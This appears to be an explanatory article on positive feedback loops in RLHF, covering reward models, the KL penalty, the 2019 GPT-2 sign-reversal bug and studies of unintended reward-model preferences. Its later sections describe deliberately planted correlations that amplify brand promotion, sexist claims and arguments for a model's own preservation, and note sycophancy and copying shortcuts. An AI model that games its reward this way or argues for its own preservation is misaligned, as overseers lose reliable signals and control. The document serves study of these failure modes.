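# Positive feedback loops in reinforcement learning from human feedback

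## How training on human ratings forms a loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it on GPT-3 in *Training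 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In the 2022 paper, raters preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

People rate answers written by the model being trained. What the model learns from one batch of ratings changes the answers that raters see in the next, which creates a loop. Developers want this loop to remove mistakes, with the model making an error less often after raters mark it down. But the loop can also strengthen a habit that nobody asked for, as OpenAI found when a coding error reversed the reward in a 2019 training run, and again with the "goblin" habit that it traced in 2026.

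### From two answers to a score

Suppose somebody asks a model why bread goes stale, and it gives two answers. Both correctly explain, in the same words, that starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises, but only the second opens with "What a wonderful question!"

In RLHF, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and produces each actual answer by sampling from that distribution. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, which developers have normally already trained to imitate answers that people wrote.

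A rater reads the plain answer and the flattering one and picks the one they prefer. The resulting comparison records which answer the rater chose, but not why. Some studies show raters more than two answers at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four, while Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine and split each ranking into pairs. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, also describes graded scales and thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, though developers often reduce a graded comparison to a win or loss before training on it.

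Ziegler and colleagues tried having raters score outputs out of ten, but two good raters would use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as raters got used to the policy's changing output. Comparisons avoid the problem of scale, but they are noisy too. When the same researchers asked raters to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Ouyang and colleagues report about 73% agreement among the raters who produced their training data.

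The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, under which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(flattering beats plain) = σ(r(flattering) − r(plain)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

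Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. Equal scores mean even chances. A difference of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 times in 100, and a difference of 3 about 95 times. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all comparisons of

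loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point above the plain one, the training loss is 0.31 when a rater prefers the flattering answer and 1.31 when a rater prefers the plain one. Each preference for the flattering answer widens the gap between the scores a little, and each preference for the plain one narrows it by more. These changes balance when raters prefer the flattering answer 73% of the time.

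The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their raters averaged zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers. A score alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad. Lambert makes the same point about the raw data, since the chosen answer may also be wrong, just less so than the alternative. Similarly, a comparison between two equally flattering answers gives no information about flattery, because whatever the reward model adds for the compliment cancels out.

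The reward gap is the difference in score between answers with some feature and otherwise similar answers without it. In the bread example, the feature is the opening compliment and the gap is 1. If the people who set the task did not want compliments rewarded, the reward model has an unintended preference.

### From a score to a changed model

The policy now trains against the reward model. It produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average on that prompt and lowers it for those that score below. No person takes part in this step, so it can run for far longer than any rater could work. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human-rated samples to fit a reward model for summaries and then trained the policy on two million answers.

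Unchecked, this training goes wrong in an obvious way. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment and nothing else, the policy produced strings of disconnected cheerful words. They therefore subtracted a charge for moving away from the reference model. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, and ρ(y) for the probability under the reference model. The policy trains on

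R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)].

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets its strength. If the policy gives the flattering answer ten times the probability that the reference model does, the penalty for that answer is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the text coherent and keeps the policy near the kind of answer the reward model was trained on.

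This objective has an exact optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues give as

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

To see why, call the distribution on the right π*, and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the policy's average reward is β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

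Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z and leaves a simple rule about odds:

odds of flattering against plain, after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β).

The rule for two answers also applies to a feature that many answers share. It is exact when the feature adds the same amount to every score and the reference model uses it equally often in good and bad answers; otherwise it is approximate. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with a compliment and the gap is 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of a compliment rise about sevenfold, and compliments appear in 7% of answers. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold, and compliments appear in more than 99%. A gap of −1 would divide the odds by the same factors, which is how raters' dislike of a habit is supposed to remove it.

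Real training runs only approach this limit. Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies were still far from the optimum after two million answers, though longer training closed most of the distance. Values of β are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. The same researchers used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries, but they had rescaled the scores, so a gap of 1 no longer corresponded to a 73% win rate.

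### Why developers collect ratings again

In offline collection, the developer gathers ratings only once, on the reference model's answers. In online collection, raters judge the current policy's answers continuously while it trains, and the developer refits the reward model along the way. In batched collection, which lies between the two, the developer finishes training the policy against a fixed reward model, gathers a new batch of ratings on the policy's answers, and repeats the process. One pass through collecting ratings, fitting the reward model and training the policy is called a round.

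The original system collected human comparisons online, meaning while the policy was training. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time: one trained the policy, one sent pairs of short video clips to a person to compare, and one refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. When they instead gathered every comparison at the start, the policy performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

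Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more data of the old kind would not help. A reward model simplifies human judgement, and training selects the simplification that errs least on the training answers, which came from the reference model. Once the policy writes differently, another simplification would err less on its answers, but even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not lead training to choose it. In the bread example, a reward model trained on answers with at most one compliment may have learned that "a compliment adds a point". Its data doesn't show how raters would react to five in a row.

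In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the Elo analogy. An answer's score is relative to the pool of answers it competed with, so developers have to relearn the reward model in every round as the pool changes. Both arguments assume that one score per answer cannot reproduce every human choice exactly, which is probably true. If it could, then with enough data the source of the answers would not matter.

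How much fresh ratings help seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline training with 60,000 ratings each. Raters preferred the online version's summaries of news articles 65% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the online version 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. The researchers warn that training runs vary a good deal and that they could not do many repeats. On the simpler task of continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two methods performed about equally well.

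Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in any one process broke the whole system, and by the time the rating company identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches for future work, and something like batches has become normal. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons weekly for about six weeks, with raters judging answers from the developer's current family of models. But not every developer has relied on fresh ratings. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their rounds could repeat indefinitely, yet most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

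### Corrective and self-reinforcing loops

Once later ratings depend on earlier training, the loop can either shrink a small deviation in the policy (a corrective loop) or enlarge it (a self-reinforcing loop). Engineers call the first negative feedback and the second positive feedback. These terms can be confusing here because negative feedback means criticism in everyday speech. A negative rating, such as a thumbs-down, a low score or a lost comparison, can drive either kind of loop.

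RLHF contains a small corrective loop that doesn't involve raters. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues raised β by up to 2% per step when the policy was further from the reference model than a chosen target, and lowered it when the policy was too close. This holds the distance steady but doesn't control how the policy changes within that distance, so all of the change could be toward giving more compliments.

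Whether the larger loop corrects a habit depends on how the reward gap changes as the habit spreads. If raters tire of compliments as they become common, flattering answers begin to lose, the next reward model has a negative gap, and the odds of a compliment fall. If raters go on liking compliments, the outcome depends on which model each round starts from. Restarting from the original reference model with the same gap and β produces the same share of compliments each time. Starting from the latest policy, and measuring the KL penalty against it, multiplies the odds again in each round. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.5, compliments then rise from 1% of answers to 7%, 36% and 80% over three rounds, even though the raters' taste hasn't changed. Growth is faster if the gap also widens from round to round.

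In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF under controlled conditions, varying which comparisons they used and which model each round started from. Over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising but the quality it should measure does not, tended to shrink from round to round, as it should in a corrective loop. But gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable, whereas policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

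A major limitation of these results is that the "raters" were a larger reward model, with seven billion parameters, whose ratings counted as correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows that repeated rounds can repair a reward model's errors when the rater is never wrong, which can't be assumed of human raters.

### What a negative rating needs in order to work

For a negative rating to correct the policy, four things have to go right.

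1. Raters see the fault. An opening compliment is hard to miss, but an invented detail about starch chemistry is easy to miss, and no rater can object to a fault that is absent from the answers on the screen.

2. They mark it down. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries and gave no instruction about copying. The trained policy copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and raters still preferred its summaries to ones that people had written.

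3. The reward model attributes the low mark to the fault. A comparison comes without a reason. If the flattering answer is also the longer one and loses, the reward model may lower its score for length and leave the compliment alone. Only other comparisons, in which length and flattery come apart, can settle the matter.

4. The score reaches the policy with the right sign and enough weight. With β at 0.1, a gap of −0.01 cuts the odds of a compliment by only a tenth. And if the sign is wrong, as in OpenAI's 2019 run, every objection from a rater makes the fault more likely.

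## The 2019 GPT-2 run that rewarded what raters marked down

In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward used to train GPT-2, so training favored the text that raters marked down. Researchers were training the model to write cheerful prose and had told raters to reject anything sexually explicit. As a result, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues describe the episode in one paragraph near the end of their paper.

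The paper's main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For the sentiment task, the researchers first trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. The model then received a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters saw four continuations of the same excerpt and picked the "most positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative", and not to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude. They also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled.

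A refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing what it does, reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The policy quickly learned to produce only explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only afterwards. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives almost the same account.

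### Why the text stayed fluent

Reversing a reward usually breaks a model in an obvious way. In *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum thread about the incident, a commenter who had made the same mistake many times said the system failed to learn. The GPT-2 run behaved differently because it had two reversals.

The paper doesn't include the faulty code, so the algebra has to be reconstructed from the description. As before, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability for an answer and ρ is the reference model's. Correct training maximises the average of

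r − β log(π/ρ).

Reversing this whole expression gives

−r + β log(π/ρ),

which rewards low scores and also rewards text that the reference model would be unlikely to write. Reversing the KL term a second time gives

−r − β log(π/ρ).

This version still rewards low scores but, like the correct one, penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Training then favours text that raters would dislike but that GPT-2 might plausibly have written.

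This reconstruction assumes that "the reward" in the researchers' description means the whole expression, not just r. Under the other reading, the bug would have reversed r and the KL term once each, so the policy would have trained on the middle expression and produced gibberish, which it did not.

The middle expression would have produced gibberish because its bonus for strange text is so large. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of the code that OpenAI released with the paper, gives a starting β of 0.15 for the sentiment task. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the policy settled on a single string of 24 tokens picked at random, log(π/ρ) would average at least 260, which is worth 39 points at that β. The scores of the reference model's answers have a standard deviation of only 1, so a continuation's content would hardly matter.

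With only the first reversal, the automatic controller that raises β when the policy drifts too far would have created a self-reinforcing loop. A higher β would have pushed the policy further away, and the controller would have responded by raising β again. The second reversal restored the controller's normal corrective effect.

One mistake could plausibly have caused both reversals. In *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024), a video script for the YouTube channel Rational Animations, Jai and Writer suggest that the KL term and the total reward both used the same inverted code. The KL term would then have changed sign twice and the score once, giving the same final expression. This is their inference, and OpenAI has not published the code that would confirm it.

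### From 1% to 80%

Reversing the reward's sign changes the optimal policy from ρ · exp(r/β) to ρ · exp(−r/β), up to a constant. A reward gap that should divide the odds of a feature therefore multiplies them instead.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1% of the reference model's continuations are explicit, they score 3 points below otherwise similar ones, and β is 0.5. The starting odds of explicit text are 1 to 99. With the correct sign, the score gap divides those odds by exp(3/0.5), or about 403, so explicit text falls to about 0.0025% of the policy's output. Reversing the sign multiplies the odds by 403 instead, and explicit text rises to about 80%.

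Now suppose that raters mark down more explicit text and the gap widens to 4. The factor becomes exp(4/0.5), or about 2,981.

| Score gap against explicit text | Share with the correct sign | Share with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 3 points | 0.0025% | 80% |
| 4 points | 0.0003% | 97% |

The same improvement in the reward model therefore makes a well-behaved policy slightly cleaner and a reversed policy much worse.

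The actual run was more extreme than this example, since the policy wrote explicit text even after innocent excerpts. Suppose the reference model would continue such an excerpt with explicit text once in 10,000 times. With a gap of 3 and β at 0.5, the reversed policy would do so about 4% of the time. With β at 0.15, the starting value in the released code, it would do so more than 99.99% of the time. The real gap must therefore have been large compared with β.

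### Why the policy chose explicit text

The task was about sentiment, so the reversed policy could have written gloomy stories. It probably wrote explicit ones instead because raters had a much firmer rule about explicit text than about gloom. A gloomy continuation can still win a comparison if the other three are gloomier, and two raters picked the same continuation as happiest only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. But an explicit continuation should never win unless all four are explicit. The reward model learns large score gaps from consistent choices, so explicit text probably had the lowest scores of anything the reference model regularly wrote.

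With the reward reversed, training with a low β strongly favours whatever scores lowest. To extend the example, suppose 20% of the reference model's continuations are gloomy and score 1 point below ordinary ones, while 1% are explicit and score 3 points below. With β at 0.5, the reversed policy writes explicit text 64% of the time and gloomy text 23% of the time. Halving β to 0.25 raises the explicit share to more than 99%, even though gloomy text was twenty times as common in the reference model.

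The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Switching entirely to a kind of text that makes up 1% of the reference model's output gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For their main sentiment models, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10 nats, which allows a complete switch to anything the reference model writes more than once in about 22,000 attempts. Even for the innocent excerpt above, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explicit continuation, switching entirely to explicit continuations takes only 9.2 nats. Ziegler and colleagues don't give the target for the faulty run, but the released code uses 6 nats, which would still allow a switch to anything more common than about 1 in 400.

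The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, since raters judged only style. In the reversed run, the text remained coherent but no longer followed from the excerpt.

### How far the gap could grow

The researchers rescaled the scores, which limited the gap somewhat. According to Hugging Face, the released code shifts and multiplies every score so that the scores of samples from the reference model have a variance of 1, both before and after the reward model trains on human choices.

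If a fraction p of these samples is explicit and scores g points lower on average, that difference alone contributes p(1 − p)g² to the variance. The total variance is 1, so a feature that appears in 1% of the samples can have a gap of at most about 10 points. Gaps of 3 and 4 points are therefore possible and would account for 9% and 16% of the variance. The limit keeps the gap from growing forever, but it is far too loose to prevent a collapse. It is higher for rarer features, at about 32 points for one that appears in one in a thousand samples.

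The limit also applies only to the reference model's own output, so scores can fall outside the usual range if the policy starts producing cruder text than the reference model ever writes. Rescaling cannot fix a reversed sign, because the multiplier is a ratio of two standard deviations, which is always positive.

### Did the raters' objections feed the loop?

In the script by Jai and Writer, raters see the policy's output become more explicit and mark it down more harshly. Each objection teaches the reward model more about what people dislike, and the reversed training then pushes the policy further toward it. Jai and Writer call this a positive feedback loop. It is a good description of what the bug could do, but the paper doesn't say it happened.

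The script also adds that one researcher made a typo before going home for the night, whereas Ziegler and colleagues mention only a refactor and don't say who wrote it. The script presents the deletion of a single minus sign as a guess. The paper doesn't include a sample of the output, the number of ratings or how long the run lasted. Most importantly, it doesn't say whether raters were judging the policy's output during training.

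Raters were probably scoring samples live during the run, though the evidence is indirect and doesn't prove it. The researchers suggest that letting any rater halt training could have prevented the problem, which would make little sense if no rater was looking at the output. They had also initially expected online collection to be crucial, so they set up fast ratings even for their offline experiments. OpenAI puts the typical delay between generating a sample and receiving its rating at about 30 minutes, fast enough for raters to influence a run overnight. However, the sentiment task didn't need live ratings, since offline collection worked equally well there.

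Fixed ratings would have been enough to cause the collapse. The main sentiment models used 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each. If 1% of continuations were explicit and spread evenly over the excerpts, about 200 comparisons would have included at least one. Raters would have rejected nearly all of these, and the reward model could have learned a large gap between the rewards for explicit and other continuations before the policy had changed. Reversed training against that fixed reward model gives the 80% in the example, with no further human input. The policy would still become more explicit as it trained, but only because it was approaching a fixed optimum.

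### What live ratings would add

Collecting new ratings during training could have changed the optimum. In the paper's online runs, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy trained, starting afresh each time and using every comparison collected so far. They kept measuring the KL penalty against the original reference model, so the share of explicit text in the example could rise from 80% to 97% only if the reward gap between explicit and other text widened.

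As explicit output became more common, the reward model would at first have received more evidence that raters disliked it. A comparison gives the reward model information about explicitness only if it includes both explicit and ordinary continuations. When 1% of the policy's output is explicit, about 4% of four-way comparisons are mixed in this way; when half is explicit, 88% are. If raters consistently rejected the explicit options, the gap between the reward model's scores for ordinary and explicit text would widen. Reversed training would then make explicit output more common, so accurate negative ratings would drive a self-reinforcing loop.

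Fewer comparisons are then useful. When 80% of the policy's output is explicit, 59% of comparisons include both explicit and non-explicit continuations, and at 97% only 11% do. Once all of the output is explicit, raters have to pick the least objectionable of four explicit continuations. Their choice then gives no information about explicitness, just as choosing between two equally flattering answers gives none about flattery. The reward model also trains on earlier comparisons, which preserve the gap, but the new ones add nothing to it.

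By picking the mildest option each time, raters would still train the reward model to score cruder text lower, and the reversed reward would push the policy toward that text. The output could then keep getting cruder after the share of explicit text had stopped rising.

Not all of the online comparisons came from the policy alone. To track progress, Ziegler and colleagues also collected comparisons with two continuations from the reference model and two from the current policy, and they could add these to the reward model's training data. If the faulty run worked this way, raters would have continued to see ordinary text beside explicit text even after the policy had collapsed, and their choices would have kept widening the gap in reward between the two. The policy would also have lost almost every time to the model it started from, which would have been a clear warning to anyone monitoring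 the run.

The rating method may also have been different. The paper's paragraph on the bug refers to "very low ratings", but raters who pick the best of four continuations don't rate any of them. The faulty run may have used the 1-to-10 scores that the researchers tried earlier, or the wording may be imprecise.

With such scores, raters could have given each of four explicit continuations the lowest mark, so their objection to explicit text would not have cancelled out. But the scores were prone to drift. A rater who had been reading explicit text for hours might have begun to give the milder examples a 2 or a 3, which would have narrowed the gap and slowed the reversed loop. In a correctly working system, the same drift would weaken the raters' control.

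### The step that failed

In this run, the score reached the policy with the wrong sign, so the last of the four conditions for a negative rating to correct the policy failed, though the other three held.

The output is good evidence that raters followed the instructions and that the reward model learned from their choices. A policy trained to minimise the reward model's score wrote what the instructions told raters to reject. If raters had ignored the rule, or if the reward model had failed to learn it, the reversed policy would probably have written gloomy prose. The score also influenced the policy strongly enough to override the excerpt the policy was supposed to continue.

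This is why Ziegler and colleagues could describe the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. It was bad by the standard of the reward model, which was trained to score short passages of fiction and did not measure most of the harm that text can do. A commenter in *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argues more generally that a system with reversed goals can pursue the worst outcome for people only if it has an accurate description of what they value. The reversed run would have had a vague target with a poor reward model, and a more precise one with more careful raters or more comparisons from them.

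## How the reward model learns a preference nobody intended

The 2019 run failed because of a bug, but a reward model can also learn to reward the wrong thing when the code is correct and every rater does the job well. Since comparisons don't include the rater's reasons, the reward model tends to credit any feature that turns up more often in winning answers than in losing ones, even if no rater noticed it.

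Suppose that in every comparison one answer is accurate and the other isn't. Raters always pick the accurate one and don't care about wording. But the policy happens to use the word "essentially" more often when its answer is right. After 100 comparisons, the data look like this:

| Comparisons | Winning answer | Losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Accurate, with "essentially" | Inaccurate, without it |
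| 4 | Accurate, without it | Inaccurate, with "essentially" |
| 60 | Accurate, without it | Inaccurate, without it |

The 60 comparisons in the last row give no information about the word, because neither answer contains it. In the other 40, the answer with the word won 36 times. A reward model that could detect only the word would therefore predict that the answer containing it wins 90% of the time, which requires a reward gap of log 9, or 2.2 points.

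A reward model that recognised accuracy perfectly would gain nothing from using the word, since accuracy explains all 100 results. Real reward models are less reliable. Suppose this one identifies the more accurate answer 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the word. The word is then a second, independent clue about which answer won, and the best-fitting scores add the two clues. Looking more accurate adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4 points, to an answer's score, and containing the word still adds the full 2.2. An answer that looks less accurate but contains "essentially" therefore outscores one that looks more accurate but doesn't contain it.

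Better judgement helps only partly. If the reward model identified the more accurate answer 99% of the time, looking accurate would earn 4.6 points, but the word would still earn 2.2. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 90% figure. The word would earn less if raters also compared equally accurate answers, because it would win only half of those comparisons.

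Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of mistake systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and an incomplete view of the situation can each make it worse.

A word is also easier to detect than accuracy, and neural networks tend to learn simple features first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified classifier learns an irrelevant feature faster than the relevant one if the irrelevant feature is common and strong enough. The proof isn't about reward models, but they may have the same problem because developers often train them only briefly. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on each rating just once to avoid overfitting.

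### A model whose better answers mentioned "AI"

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately created such a correlation. They trained a language model to give two kinds of answer whenever a prompt contained a certain common phrase. About half the answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", even when it wasn't relevant. The rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

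The researchers then put this policy through one round of ordinary RLHF. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1, instead of human raters, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then paired the top and bottom answers for each prompt as a comparison.

When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which mentioned "AI", it picked the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But in the comparisons used for training, better answers tended to contain the word. In 41.21% of pairs, only the winning answer contained it, and in 0.12%, only the losing answer did.

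Human raters produced much the same pattern. The researchers recruited 20 people through Prolific, a crowdworking site, to pick the best and worst of four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The word appeared only in the best answer in 36.05% of cases and only in the worst in 1.31%.

A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to reward the word "AI", even though GPT-4.1 usually picked answers without it. On 1,000 new pairs of answers with similar content, the reward model gave the answer containing "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time. Answers with the word averaged 5.84 points, compared with 5.23 for those without it.

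Training the policy on this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. Only about a fifth of the prompts contained the special phrase, so the word must have spread to prompts where the policy had rarely used it before. GPT-4.1 judged that the answers had improved, so a developer who tracked only their quality would have thought training was going well. The share also reached 1.00 under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

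### How much of the rise came from the reward model

The rise to 1.00 came from both the reward model's preference for the word and the policy's tendency to use it in its better answers. This tendency would spread the word even if the reward model had no preference for it, because training that favours good answers also favours any feature that is more common in them.

The scores suggest that the second cause was larger. Among the policy's own answers, those with the word scored about 8.5 points higher on average than those without it, but the difference was only 0.6 points on the pairs with similar content. Most of that 8.5-point gap therefore probably reflected quality.

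Hahm and colleagues also tested each cause separately. To test the policy's habit, they used four reward models trained by other developers. When two answers had similar content, all four models usually gave the one containing the word a lower score. The researchers then used these models for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The word still became more common as N grew.

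To test the effect of the reward model's preference, the researchers started with two new policies whose answers were no better when they mentioned "AI", and trained them on reward models fitted to the original comparisons. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These results are a better guide to what an unintended preference in the reward model does by itself. However, they come from the point in training when the answers were best, so they aren't directly comparable with the rise to 1.00.

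The researchers then varied how much better the answers with "AI" were, using best-of-N sampling throughout. In the original set-up, going from one sample to 16 raised the share of answers containing the word from 20% to 60%. When the answers with the word were only slightly better, the share rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share didn't rise. In that case, the word appeared only in the losing answer in 9.21% of pairs and only in the winning answer in 5.74%.

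Even a slight advantage can have a large effect because a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. If answers with some feature are slightly but reliably better, they win almost as often as if they were far better, so the reward model is trained on nearly the same data.

The effect extended beyond the word "AI". With the same method, the researchers used best-of-N sampling to amplify promotion of Nike and Tesla, populist and sexist claims, and arguments for the model's own preservation. Further rounds of rating reduced the original effect, as did reward models designed to resist such errors, but both also lowered quality somewhat.

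Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces a correlation this strong. Weaker correlations probably do arise by themselves. Hahm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that reward models trained on data about truthfulness can show political bias.

### Raters who favour the feature themselves

An unintended preference can also arise because raters like a feature that the people who set the task don't want. Developers can check for this by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. If raters have no preference, the reward model probably gave the feature credit for something else that came with it. If they prefer the answers with the feature, the reward model has learned their taste correctly. The right kind of extra comparisons can fix misplaced credit, but more ratings from the same people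 would only reinforce a preference they actually hold.

Both causes may help explain why the summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 mostly copied whole sentences from the Reddit posts and news articles they were summarising. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, they judged the copying model accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained only to imitate human summaries paraphrased more and was accurate on 8 posts and 19 articles, often because it mixed up names. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied too, and was accurate when it did. Raters who marked down errors would therefore have rewarded copying even if they didn't care about it.

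But this doesn't fully explain why raters preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. A baseline that took the first three sentences beat the human summaries even more often, 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. It also beat the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking mainly for copied text. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful, so raters who took this shortcut could work faster. The researchers didn't notice this during training, partly because collecting ratings online made quality control harder. The evidence isn't conclusive, because raters may have preferred copied text partly for its accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how many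 of the human summaries contained errors.

Agreement with the user may be a more recent example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that comparisons favour answers that endorse the user's views. It adds that researchers often can't tell whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both make the policy more agreeable.

Formatting is harder to classify. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 comparisons in which members of the public chose between answers from more than 70 language models. Lists appeared in 39% of the winning answers and 32% of the losing ones, and bold text in 8% and 5%. The researchers conclude that people prefer these formats, but the same pattern would also appear if better models used more lists.

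A more decisive test of AI raters compared answers containing a format with copies that had the format removed but were otherwise unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with lists about 76% and the one with emojis about 87%. Developers who use such a model in place of human raters will therefore pass its preference for formatting on to the reward model, even if the comparisons contain no misleading correlations.

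### How few comparisons it takes

A reward model can acquire a strong preference from very few comparisons. Zhang and colleagues started with a public dataset and removed every comparison in which an answer contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the winning answer had the format and the losing answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and used 200 pairs per format to test how often it scored the formatted version of an answer higher.

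| Added comparisons, as a share of the dataset | Version with a list scores higher | Version with bold text scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is probably around 100 comparisons. That was enough to raise the figure for lists by 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the 57.5% for bold text in the first row as a significant bias that survived the filtering, but with only 200 test pairs, it is barely outside the range that chance would produce.

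Although the added pairs made up less than 1% of the dataset, they had a large effect because they were its only examples of lists and all favored the same format. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, so quality couldn't explain the preference.

Ordinary raters would rarely produce data this clean, because two real answers usually differ in many ways. Hahm and colleagues tested a more realistic case by mixing their "AI" comparisons, in which the winner was also the better answer, into an ordinary dataset. Under best-of-N sampling, when these comparisons made up 5% of the data, the word became more common by about as much as with the original dataset. They also tried 3%, but report that the effect emerged only at 5%. The higher threshold makes sense if the reward model learned to link part of the preference to quality rather than to the word, although the two studies measured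 different things.

A rare feature may need less data than a common one to become an unintended preference. For a common feature, the training data includes many comparisons where raters chose the answer with the feature and many where they chose the answer without it. When a feature appears in only a few dozen comparisons, a handful of careless ratings or a chance run of good answers containing it can determine how the reward model scores it.

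### Measuring what a reward model has absorbed

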